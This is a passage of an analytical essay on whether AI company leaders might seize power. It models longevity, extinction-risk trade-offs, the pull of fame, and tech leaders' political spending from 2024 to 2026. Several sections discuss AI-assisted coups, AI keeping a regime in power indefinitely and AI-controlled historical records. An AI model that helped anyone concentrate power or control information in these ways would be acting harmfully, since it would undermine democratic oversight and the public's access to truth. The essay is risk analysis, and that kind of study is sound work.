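| Curvature (γ) | Value of a year to the average person, in years of consumption | Value to someone who consumes 100 times as much | Share of spending that richer person would give up to live 1% longer |
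|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 10% |
| 1.26 | 6 | 29 | 24% |
| 2 | 6 | 699 | 87% |

If an extra dollar were worth as much to the rich as to everyone else, the rich would give up a smaller share of their spending than anyone else to live longer. The faster the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, the larger the share the rich would give up. With γ at 2, unlimited wealth could raise the richer person's lifetime utility by only about 0.1%, while doubling their remaining years would double it.

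Extra years are therefore an exception to premise 4, because their value doesn't fall the way the value of money does. HM Treasury uses a lower discount rate for health for the same reason.

Like the figures for money, these are extrapolated from ordinary people to very rich ones, and a modest change in γ moves the result from 29 to 699. Hall and Jones had evidence about countries in mind. Americans devoted 5.2% of total resources to health care in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000, and the model suggests the best share would probably pass 30% by the middle of this century. They also point out that the share would stop rising if money could no longer buy extra years, for example because nobody could live past 100.

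### Longer lives and the risk of extinction

Jones used the same formula to ask how much risk of human extinction people should accept for the benefits of AI. In his model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and 1% of people die each year. AI raises growth to 10% but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. The table gives the largest chance worth accepting if AI only raises growth, if it makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and if it raises growth to 10% and also halves the death rate.

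| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, halving the death rate changes the answer greatly, while infinite wealth hardly changes it. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both concern how long people live, so the falling value of extra consumption doesn't shrink the gain from living longer.

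Jones warns that his models can't give an exact answer. They leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. They also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would dispute.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) includes the option of waiting to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. He counts only the interests of people alive now, whereas his 2003 argument for accepting very long delays counted everyone who might ever live. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

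His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately rather than never raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

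Bostrom then relaxes these assumptions to allow for people caring less about a tenth century of life than about their next decade. He uses a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, taken from research in health economics. This change alone lowers the 97% only to about 93%. So someone could take extraordinary risks to live much longer even if they were very cautious with money, as in the earlier example, where γ for money was 1.26 and a thousandfold increase in a fortune did not justify a 5% chance of ending up with $1 million.

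Discounting the future makes more difference. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years are worth only 1.8 times as much as 40, and the limit falls to about 44%. Few people plan for the year 3000, so the limit for a real leader may be closer to 44% than to 97%.

Waiting is also attractive if it makes AI safer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years with it. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delays are eight months and 2.6 years, respectively. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system.

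Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

Bostrom also argues that people who are old, ill or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. This is compatible with Hall and Jones, because a richer person would pay more dollars for an extra year of life, but someone who gambles with their life risks years to gain years. In the formula x × u(c), the value of each year then cancels out if consumption stays the same. Winning the gamble would also make a poor person's life much better, while a billionaire would gain little except the extra years.

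### What founders have paid for

Technology founders have put a lot of money into research on ageing. According to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026), Google's co-founder Larry Page started the trend in 2013 by funding a division called Calico. Altos Labs began in 2022 with $3 billion, some of which reportedly came from Jeff Bezos. Brian Armstrong helped start NewLimit the same year, and the journalist Amy Dockser Marcus reports that it has raised over $200 million from investors including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund.

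Altman is the only one of these backers who runs a leading AI company. The startup Retro Biosciences announced in mid-2022 that it had raised $180 million to add ten years to the average human lifespan. MIT Technology Review's *Sam Altman invested $180 million into a company trying to delay death* (2023) revealed that all of the money came from him.

Altman's investment is strong evidence that he thinks the research is worthwhile, but only weak evidence about how long he wants to live, because he could have invested to make money or to spare other people from illness. The companies talk about illness at least as much as about long life. Altos Labs' *About* page gives the company's mission as reversing disease, injury and disability by rejuvenating cells, and NewLimit's slogan is "Diseases, then longevity."

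Bostrom cites his own writing and Amodei's from 2024 when he claims that superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore youthful health. But Amodei's hopes for medicine leave the same question open, because someone can want cures for everybody without wanting to live for centuries.

The human trials are at an early stage. Retro's first drug, RTR-242, is meant to help ageing cells clear damaged proteins. Inc. Russia reported in August 2026 that the company was expanding its first trial, in Australia, from 76 healthy volunteers to 108 to test higher doses. Retro's chief executive said the preliminary data showed no serious side effects. The company hopes to try the drug on people with Alzheimer's disease next, but has no evidence yet that it helps them.

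A more ambitious approach, cellular reprogramming, tries to return old cells to a younger state. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported in June that a clinical trial of the technique had treated its first patient. Life Biosciences, the company behind the trial, is injecting its treatment, ER-100, into the eyes of people with glaucoma. Newsbeast's *Εμμονή με την αιώνια νεότητα για τους δισεκατομμυριούχους της Σίλικον Βάλεϊ* later reported that three patients had received it without serious side effects, and that two could see significantly better on a standard test. A glaucoma specialist who was not involved called this exciting but very early. He thought the treatment might have improved the signals from surviving tissue without regenerating any.

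Neither trial can show whether people live longer. One is testing whether healthy volunteers tolerate a drug, and the other will involve 12 patients for up to five years. A leader who expects centuries of extra life is therefore relying on what future AI might discover.

If ordinary research slowed aging, leaders would have less reason to hurry AI. Bostrom imagines that we become confident the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it.

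Some people don't want a much longer life. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which it is unfortunate to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. For a leader who felt this way, extra years would add little after a certain point, so this motive would barely affect them. Bostrom suspects that much of the view's appeal comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those patients valued the time they had left, but they were not asked whether they wanted another thousand years.

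### Whether power would buy more years

Money can pay for existing treatments and for research into new ones. A leader with $100 billion could found 33 companies with as much starting capital as Altos. But more money can't make a five-year trial finish in one year, because doctors have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

A ruler could abolish the requirement for drug trials, but would then be taking untested drugs. Founders who find one country's rules too slow can already legally run trials in another. Retro is running its first trial in Australia, where the rules allow faster safety studies, according to Newsbeast's *Επανάσταση στη μακροζωία*.

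Medical knowledge is also easy to share, and a treatment for ageing works just as well for a leader if their rivals take it too. Wanting to live longer therefore gives a leader a reason to build AI quickly, and perhaps recklessly, but that wish alone is not a reason to seize power.

That further reason would have to be a fear of missing out on the treatment. We can use the earlier break-even formula with expected years of life in place of utility:

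p* = (years now − years after failure) / (years after success − years after failure)

Suppose a leader expects to live 40 more years without the treatment, but only 20 if they try to seize power and fail, because they could be imprisoned or killed. Suppose also that seizing power would give them a 90% chance of getting the treatment.

| Chance of getting the treatment lawfully | p* if treatment raises 40 years to 50 | p* if treatment raises 40 years to 1,400 |
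|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 86% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% |
| 0% | 69% | 2% |

A leader would need good odds of success to risk their life seizing power for the ten extra years that Retro is aiming at, even if they were certain not to get those years otherwise. The prospect of living for centuries could justify an attempt with poor odds, but only for a leader who thought they had little chance of getting the treatment lawfully. As that chance improves, they have more to lose by risking their life.

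A leader might fear that governments will delay the technology, and in that case age matters much more than wealth. Suppose the treatment would be ready today under the leader's own rule, but a lawful pause would delay it by ten years. Someone who expects to live 40 more years has about a 78% chance of surviving the pause, so their threshold is also about 78%. For an older leader who expects to live ten more years, or five after a failed attempt, the threshold is about 37%.

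These figures assume that AI developed without the pause is safe. If it isn't, leaders who seize power to speed up AI would expose themselves to the dangers the pause was meant to prevent. For example, if rushing carried a 20% risk of killing everyone, and each year of the pause would cut that risk by a tenth, the younger leader's threshold would rise from 78% to 91%.

They would also have plenty of lawful allies. Bostrom says 170,000 people die each day, and many patients and their families would support a campaign for faster research. He does warn that a badly designed pause in AI development could backfire. If it exempted national security, for example, AI work might shift to the military, and the risk of an AI-assisted coup could rise.

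The other fear is that treatment will be rationed. A government might reserve a scarce treatment for the sickest or the youngest, but a billionaire could travel to a country with different rules or pay to expand production. A rival who had seized power and controlled the treatment would be harder to get around. A leader who seized power to prevent that would be acting out of the same fear of being ruined anyway that lowered the threshold for money.

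Ruling as a dictator could get a leader killed. The 1,400-year life expectancy assumes an annual risk of death of about 0.07%. If being a dictator added a 1% chance each year of dying in a coup or an assassination, that expectancy would fall to about 93 years. With the same added risk, someone who expects to live another 40 years would lose only about 11 of them. People who think they might live for centuries should therefore be much more reluctant to take that risk.

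However, a leader who expected to live for centuries might want control of the world to make it safe. War, terrorism or a rival's AI might also add 1% a year to the risk of death for someone who stays out of power, and over centuries that would matter just as much. The leader would have to believe that they could remove those dangers without making themselves a target, and that the AI systems guarding them would stay loyal for a thousand years.

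## How leaders want to be remembered

Medicine may never extend anyone's life by centuries, but people have long hoped to live on in others' memories instead. An AI company leader might want to go down in history as the person who ended disease or began a new age. Unlike status among living rivals, this depends mostly on the opinions of people who haven't been born yet. The leader can't pay them, and they may admire or despise the leader for reasons nobody can foresee.

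The wish for lasting fame has led some people to give up power and others to take it.

### Fame as a reason to obey the law

In *Federalist 72* (1788), a newspaper essay supporting the proposed American constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued against a ban on re-electing presidents. He called the love of fame "the ruling passion of the noblest minds" and thought it would lead people to take on long and difficult projects for the public benefit, but only if they expected to finish them rather than leave them, and their own reputation, to successors who might be incompetent or hostile. He also thought that an ambitious president with no lawful way to stay in office would be much more tempted to stay unlawfully.

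So Hamilton expected the love of fame to keep leaders honest only while they could still win fame lawfully. By his reasoning, an AI company leader has good reason to obey the law if they expect to finish their work, but less if they expect the board to dismiss them or the government to take over the company. Hamilton's fear may have been exaggerated, though. The United States adopted a two-term limit in 1951, and the presidents who completed two terms between then and 2017 all left on schedule.

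The historian Douglass Adair took up Hamilton's phrase in *Fame and the Founding Fathers*, the title essay of a 1974 collection. He argued that the leaders of the American Revolution wanted the praise of later generations, and this wish turned their personal ambition into public service. Adair drew on a ranking by the English philosopher Francis Bacon, who gave the highest honour to founders of states and the next highest to lawgivers. But Bacon's examples of founders included Julius Caesar, who helped to destroy a republic, so someone who accepted the ranking could seek the highest honour by overthrowing a constitution as well as by writing one.

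George Washington won fame by giving up power. He commanded the army that won the Revolutionary War, and by 1783 many of his officers were unpaid and angry with Congress. Caesar and Oliver Cromwell had used loyal armies to take over their governments. Washington instead returned his commission to Congress that December and went home to his farm. According to a second-hand story from a painter, King George III said that if Washington gave up command, he would be the greatest man in the world. In 1789 Washington became the first president, partly because he had shown he could be trusted with power.

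An AI company leader could seek fame in the same way, by handing control of a very powerful system to the public. But people can only give up power they already hold, so a leader might justify gathering power by promising to give it up later. The Roman general Sulla resigned as dictator, but only after marching on Rome and having his enemies killed, and few people admire him as they admire Washington.

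### Fame as a reason to seize power

In January 1838 Abraham Lincoln, then a 28-year-old state legislator, gave an address to the Young Men's Lyceum of Springfield, Illinois, on how American political institutions might survive. He agreed that the love of fame had served the founders' generation well, because they were attempting something new and anyone who wanted fame expected to win it by making the attempt succeed. But by the time he spoke, they had succeeded and had already won that fame.

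Lincoln thought that many able people would be content with a seat in Congress or the presidency, but that an Alexander, a Caesar or a Napoleon would not, because "towering genius disdains a beaten path". He thought such people see no distinction in adding to monuments that commemorate somebody else. He expected them to be at least as willing to win fame by doing good as by doing harm, but if nothing remained to build, they would pull down what others had built.

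Lincoln's warning applies less to today's AI company leaders, because they are not on a beaten path. If their technology does what they hope, they can become famous by building it. The warning applies more to their successors, and to any leader who sees a rival about to get the credit. It might also apply more widely if AI systems began to make most of the important discoveries, because ruling might then be one of the few ways left for people to do something great.

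Aristotle argued in *Politics* that lack of money is not why people seize power. He was replying to Phaleas of Chalcedon, who thought that giving citizens equal property would prevent crime. Aristotle answered that people also commit crimes to enjoy things they desire but do not need. He thought that the greatest crimes come from wanting too much, and that people do not become tyrants to escape the cold.

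That contradicts premise 4 of the wealth argument, although Aristotle did not say that all tyrants want fame. He also observed that killing a tyrant brings great honour, unlike killing a thief, and that some people attack tyrants to make a name for themselves. An engineer who exposed a plot inside an AI company might become famous too, so the love of fame can also motivate people to stop a seizure of power.

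### Experiments on legacy

Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, tested whether people become more generous towards the future when they think about how others will remember them. They randomly assigned 312 Americans either to write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for or to write nothing. Everyone then had a chance to win $10 and could promise part of it to an environmental charity. The essay writers offered $3.34 on average and the others $2.31, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. Because the control group wrote no essay, the effort of writing about something serious may explain part of the gap.

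A larger study, *The impact of place and legacy framing on climate action* (Wickersham, Zaval and colleagues, 2020), dealt with that problem by having the control group write instructions for making scrambled eggs. Its 988 participants were spread evenly across ages from 18 to 87. Averaged over three age groups, people who wrote about their legacy offered about $3.89, and those who wrote about eggs offered about $3.35. The effect was only about half as large as before, and this was not an independent replication, since Zaval worked on both studies. A third group, who wrote about a place they loved and how climate change might damage it, offered about $3.99, so thinking about one's legacy had no special advantage.

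*Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Hurlstone, Price and colleagues) found that messages about leaving a good legacy made players more willing to sacrifice for later generations. In *The Andrew Carnegie Effect* (Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni, 2025), a writing or reflection task on the same theme led people who would otherwise think mainly of their families to allocate more of their wealth to collective causes.

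We can't learn much about coups from these studies, because the sums were small and nobody had an opportunity to gain power by harming others. Zaval and colleagues also told their essay writers to think about the positive impact they would have, while someone who wants to be a conqueror like Alexander has a different kind of legacy in mind.

Later research separated two wishes that the essay had combined. The psychologist Stylianos Syropoulos told Vail (2022), in *Stylianos Syropoulos on legacy motivations*, that some people want their actions to improve the world whether or not anyone remembers them, while others mainly want their names remembered. In his surveys, those who wanted to have an impact tended to act in environmentally friendly ways whether or not others could see. Those who wanted a reputation did so only when others could see, and otherwise tended to do less than people who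 cared little about reputation.

*The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* (Zha, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested the two wishes in an experiment with 230 people in China. Each participant had ten tokens to keep or put into a shared forest account. If the participant and two simulated players contributed at least 15 tokens in total, the next generation of players would receive resources too. People who had written about having an impact gave 6.48 tokens on average, and the control group gave 5.67. People who had written about their reputation gave 6.01, which was not significantly more than the control group. The choices were anonymous, so giving more could not improve anyone's reputation. The difference between the impact and reputation groups could also be due to chance.

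If these findings apply to company leaders, wanting a good reputation does little to deter them from plotting in secret unless they think ahead to when everyone finds out. A successful seizure could not stay secret for long, because a ruler has to give orders that people can see.

### When the fear of infamy deters

The prospect of being remembered badly would deter a leader from seizing power only if the leader cares what later generations think, expects them to judge the seizure a crime, and expects to have no control over that judgement.

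Many people care how they are remembered, but some care about other things more. In 1793 the French revolutionary Georges Danton told the national assembly that he did not mind if his name was blighted, so long as France was free. An AI company leader with an equally extreme wish to have an impact might accept infamy to bring about a future they believed in.

Some people would rather be infamous than forgotten. According to ancient writers, Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus in the fourth century BC so that people would remember him. The Ephesians banned his name, but a historian wrote it down anyway.

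With logarithmic utility, the leader in the main example stood to lose five of eight tenfold increases in wealth. Suppose this leader values lasting admiration at another five, obscurity at zero, and lasting disgrace at minus five. Suppose also that a failed attempt always brings disgrace, and that a successful one brings admiration unless later generations condemn it. The table gives the probability of success at which the leader breaks even, and "never" means that even certain success would not make the attempt worthwhile.

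| Chance that later generations condemn a successful seizure | Leader who would be admired for lawful work | Leader who would otherwise be forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 56% |
| 25% | 97% | 65% |
| 50% | Never | 77% |
| 100% | Never | Never |

Without any concern for fame, the threshold was 62.5%. These values are invented, but they show that the wish to be remembered can raise or lower it. The threshold is higher for leaders who already expect a good name, because they have a lot to lose, and slightly lower for those who expect obscurity and feel sure of later praise. For a leader like Herostratus, who valued disgrace as highly as admiration and expected obscurity otherwise, it would be zero, because even a failed attempt would bring enough fame to make up for the lost fortune.

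### Usurpers whom people admire

Later generations do not always condemn people who seize power. Augustus, Caesar's heir, won a civil war and became the first Roman emperor. During his rise, he and his allies had hundreds of their political enemies killed. In a 2018 interview with *The New Yorker*, Mark Zuckerberg called him one of the most fascinating figures in history. "Basically, through a really harsh approach, he established two hundred years of world peace," Zuckerberg said, adding that this had involved trade-offs.

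Zuckerberg's comments show that someone can know what Augustus did and still find much to admire in him two thousand years later. An AI company leader who expected to end war or disease might hope to be remembered the same way. Zuckerberg was discussing the trade-offs in a historical case and did not suggest that anyone should repeat it, and his comments are not evidence that he wants political power.

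That would be risky to count on, because most of the two centuries of peace came after Augustus died, so his reputation depended partly on what his successors did. Hamilton's departing president worried about this. A leader who seized power and brought about a disaster, or whose successors did, would have no peace to set against the crime. Moral standards also change. Ancient conquerors expected praise for killing and enslaving their enemies, but many people now find those deeds repellent.

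### Trying to control the record

Rulers can try to shape how they are remembered. Augustus wrote an account of his achievements to be inscribed on bronze at his tomb, and copies went up in the provinces. It presents his rise as the rescue of the republic. But a century later the historian Tacitus recorded what the emperor's critics had said, including that the peace he brought was bloody.

Joseph Stalin had extensive control over what people in the Soviet Union could read. Censors removed his victims from photographs, and an official history glorified him. He died in 1953. Three years later his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced his crimes in a speech to party officials, and in 1961 the government removed Stalin's body from the mausoleum in Red Square and renamed Stalingrad. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975 and was buried in a vast monument that his regime had built.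 In 2019 an elected government moved his remains to an ordinary cemetery.

These cases show that a ruler's control of the record can end soon after the ruler dies, but the final verdict may still be unjust. In a 2019 poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, about 70% of Russians said that Stalin had played a positive role in their country's history. The examples are also biased, because people know about attempts to falsify history only when the attempts fail.

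AI could make such control more durable. If people learned history mainly from AI systems that a ruler controlled, the ruler could change what all of them were told at once. Earlier rulers needed censors, teachers and archivists, any of whom could keep a forbidden book. And if AI kept a regime in power indefinitely, no successor would open the archives. A leader who expected this could stop worrying about how they would be remembered.

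Aristotle wrote that tyrants enjoy flattery, which no free-spirited person would offer. A leader who only wants people to repeat their name might be satisfied with forged praise, such as schoolbooks they had ordered, but one who wants to deserve admiration would know that the books weren't evidence that they did.

### What AI company leaders have said

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei complained that many public figures in AI, including company leaders, talk as if it were their mission to bring about a new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He called it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world unilaterally. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had seen people damage their thinking by coming to depend on a crowd's approval.

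Musk has drawn a distinction close to Syropoulos's. At a *New York Times* conference in November 2023, he said he cared about "the reality of goodness, not the perception of it". He was answering questions about advertisers who were leaving his social network after he had endorsed an antisemitic post, for which he apologised. The remark was therefore also a way of defending himself.

Altman has compared OpenAI's work to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In a 2023 interview with *The New York Times*, he pointed out that he shares a birthday with the project's scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. The comparison suggests he thinks his work may be historic, but it is weak evidence that he wants fame. Oppenheimer is also remembered as much for his regrets as for his success, which makes him an odd model for someone who wants fame.

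These statements are weak evidence of what the speakers would do if they had to choose between their reputation and power. People who badly want a place in history have good reason not to say so, because others think less of them if they want it too openly. Amodei's essay may be more useful as a standard that employees could hold him to than as evidence of what he would do.

### What a lawful career already offers

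Money can buy part of the legacy these leaders might want. It can put their names on hospitals and universities, and a large enough gift can change how people remember a donor, as Andrew Carnegie's libraries did. But it can't make future generations care about the donor, and many buildings are named after rich people who are otherwise forgotten.

Leaders have a better chance of being remembered well for running a leading AI company than for seizing power. If AI does cure major diseases, historians will probably write about the people who built it, and a leader who has stayed within the law can look forward to that without fearing what will come out later. Seizing power would add a kind of fame that no company can offer, since nobody has ever ruled the whole world, but historians who might have written about the cures would write about the coup instead.

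The exceptions are leaders who think they are about to lose their place in history. Suppose a founder has spent 20 years on AI and expects a rival to finish first, or officials to take over the project and claim the credit. That founder resembles Hamilton's president, who has to leave the work to others, and the person Lincoln feared, who finds the glory already taken. Governments and boards could reduce the danger by giving founders an honourable way to leave. Washington went home with the thanks of Congress, and founders would find it easier to hand over control if the public gave them some of the credit.

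## What technology leaders did with money and office in politics, 2024 to 2026

Leaders' statements about their own motives are weak evidence, so it helps to look at their spending. Between 2024 and 2026, AI company leaders and investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into American elections, and some took government jobs. None of this was a seizure of power, but it may show whether people who can already buy anything they want for themselves still want influence over other people.

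### How many billionaires seek office

In *Billionaire Politicians*, Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2023) studied 2,072 people on the *Forbes* list of the world's billionaires. Of these, 242, or 11.7%, had sought or held a formal political post, such as legislator, minister, mayor or ambassador. This excludes 37 people who were in politics before they got rich. The rate is high even compared with other elites. In an earlier study of American lawyers, businesspeople, educators and activists, fewer than 4% of those who had considered running for office did so.

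But China accounts for 116 of the 242, and members of its parliamentary bodies mostly approve what party leaders have already decided. Without the Chinese billionaires, the share falls to about 7%. In the United States, the share was 3.7%, or 21 of 569 people.

Billionaires in autocracies were nearly six times as likely to go into politics as those in democracies (about 29% versus 5%). Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that the rich in autocracies need office, or the ruler's favour, to protect what they own. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when he fell out with Vladimir Putin's government, which arrested him in 2003 and froze his assets. He spent a decade in prison and came out with a tiny fraction of his fortune.

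In a democracy with reliable courts, billionaires can criticise the government and stay rich. They can also get much of what they want by funding candidates, owning media companies and knowing politicians. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman said a presidential campaign would cost "just one quarter's dividend".

We therefore can't infer from the low American rate how many billionaires want power. Someone who never runs for office may have no interest in power, or may already have enough influence without the campaigning and scrutiny. The rate may also have risen. The researchers used the 2017 *Forbes* list, as they explained in Good Authority, a political science website, and several American billionaires ran for president or considered it after Donald Trump showed that a billionaire could win.

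### Musk's donations and his government job

Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026). ABC News' *Musk still plans a major role in midterm elections* reports that Trump said Musk also spent a month and a half campaigning for him in Pennsylvania. In 2025 Musk became a senior adviser to the president and led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut federal spending.

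Musk's government job gave him power that money can't buy. A billionaire can fund a clinic or stop funding it, but only a government can close its own aid agency. *Elon Musk's Terrible, Horrible, No Good Very Bad Two Weeks*, from the opinion newsletter The Big Picture, blames Musk for the cuts to American foreign aid and relays a journalist's accounts of people in South Sudan who died after losing treatment. Musk insists that the cuts killed nobody.

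Working for the government may also have cost Musk money. Tesla's sales and profits fell sharply in early 2025, while protesters gathered outside its showrooms. But the company also faced stronger competition and was switching its factories to a new version of its best-selling car. In April, Musk told investors that he would soon spend much less time on DOGE. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says He Is 'Not MAGA' and Feels 'Foolish'* (2026) reports that he left in May, when his term as a "special government employee" ended. Federal law limits such appointments to 130 days a year, so his departure doesn't show whether he wanted to stop working for the government.

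That spring, Musk's political groups also spent more than $20 million on a race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, and their candidate lost. In May he said he would do "a lot less" political spending, but would spend again if he saw a reason to (Mesa, 2026, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*). He then quarrelled publicly with Trump over the president's tax and spending bill, and later made up with him.

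Elon Musk ended up spending $486 million on the 2026 midterm elections, nearly $200 million more than in 2024, according to a Bloomberg total quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). Most of it went to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but must work independently of the candidates they support. Musk's own America PAC was one of the largest.

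Other people from the technology industry took government posts. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, became the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that Michael made up to $24 million by selling shares in Musk's xAI after the Pentagon had signed deals with the company. The sale doesn't show why he took the job, since officials often have to sell shares that conflict with their duties.

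### The AI industry's committees

AI investors and executives launched a super PAC network called Leading the Future in August 2025 to push for light federal rules for AI in place of separate state laws. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the network copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of raising a very large fund, rewarding friendly candidates in both parties and punishing hostile ones. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. The biggest named donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, their firm, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna.

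Meta set up its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to oppose state regulation of AI. On the other side, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025), two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to support candidates who wanted more regulation. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million by the summer of 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic said its donations could not be used to influence federal elections, so its $40 million was presumably for other advocacy.

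The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a law requiring large AI companies to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary in June 2026.

### The November elections

In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The table shows what the biggest spenders with an interest in AI got for their money. The figures for the two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

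| Donor or network | Aim | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Republican control of at least part of Congress | $486 million | Democrats won both chambers |
| Public First | Stricter rules for AI | More than $63 million | 10 of its 17 candidates won |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules for AI | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates won |

Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed were in safe seats, which inflated its success rate. Several of its riskier picks lost, including a Republican senator in South Carolina. The winners Public First backed included the legislators behind two of the strictest state AI laws.

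Musk put roughly $224 million into Texas, most of it behind Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Paxton lost by 12 points. Nationally, candidates backed by America PAC had lost 29 races and won three by the morning after the election, with 12 still undecided, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's $445 Million Midterm Bet Backfires as Democrats Sweep Texas* (2026). Two weeks later, Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" and would spend less if he could do it again.

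This record has at least three possible interpretations. Very rich people may spend money on power once they have everything else, which would make premise 4 of the wealth argument false. Technology leaders may be defending their businesses, as companies have always done. Or lawful influence may be so cheap and safe that they have no reason to seize power.

### Whether the spending shows a taste for power

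Musk's half a billion dollars in donations is weaker evidence that he badly wants power than the amount suggests. In *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas*, Barrett (2026) calculates that the donations known at the time came to about 0.05% of his fortune, equivalent to someone with $400,000 spending $200. If the leader in our main example would give up at most 0.05% of the fortune for political influence, the 62.5% threshold for seizing power would hardly change. The donations set only a very low minimum for how much Musk values political influence.

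Time, reputation and control of a company are harder for rich leaders to replace than money, so giving them up is better evidence of a desire for political influence. By that standard, Musk's conduct in 2024 and 2025 is better evidence than his much larger donations in 2026. He spent weeks campaigning and then months in Washington while Tesla struggled. He said he "didn't put a lot of personal attention" into the 2026 campaigns because he was concentrating on SpaceX and Tesla.

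His stated aim was also defensive. According to Radio Generation's *Elon Musk admits costly political spending failed to shift US power balance* (2026), he wanted to keep one party from controlling the presidency, the House and the Senate at once. The Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság's *Elon Musk ezzel végleg szakít Trumppal?* (2026) adds that he was thinking of 2029, when a Democratic president might take office with a Democratic Congress. Someone who mainly dislikes interference, as many participants in the auction experiment seemed to, might want this. But this aim can't explain his spending in 2024, when the party he backed won the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

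If technology leaders mostly wanted power for themselves, we would expect them to ask for posts and personal authority, not just policies, and to keep spending when it hurt their companies. Musk's time at DOGE fits the first prediction and may fit the second, though he may not have foreseen the damage to Tesla. Few others fit either prediction. Brockman and the two investors gave money but did not run for office, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September 2026, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The article gives no reason.

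### Whether it was a defence of business

Leading the Future behaved much like an ordinary trade lobby. It focused on one issue, supported both parties and preferred likely winners. Both AI networks spent heavily in the primaries, then largely stopped funding candidates in contested general elections as voters turned against AI and data centres.

The sums also make sense as an investment. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the Brockmans' political giving for the midterms at $50 million. Brockman had testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, so the donations would pay for themselves if they raised the stake's value by about 0.17%. An extra dollar matters less to someone the richer they are, but as Bernoulli noted about small bets, this makes almost no difference when the change in wealth is so small. A billionaire who cared only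 about money could therefore make these donations and still refuse to risk prison for a larger fortune.

Some of the money may have been spent to stay in Trump's favour. In October 2025, an unnamed person familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face" that the super PAC Leading the Future had hired a Democratic operative. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* suggests the warning worked, because the group's first two advertisements praised a "Trump Conservative" and attacked a Democrat. By May 2026 it was supporting Trump-backed Republicans in several Senate primaries, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026), though it still backed some Democrats for the House. The group may have planned to support those Republicans anyway. But if it was giving in to pressure,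 its donors had less power over politicians than the size of their fund suggests.

Barrett reports that the Texas governor's office oversaw more than $1.6 billion in tax incentives for Musk's companies, and that the companies also depend on the state for permits, water and electricity. If a similar sum were at stake again, the $224 million Musk spent in Texas would be worth it if it raised their chance of getting the incentives by 14 percentage points.

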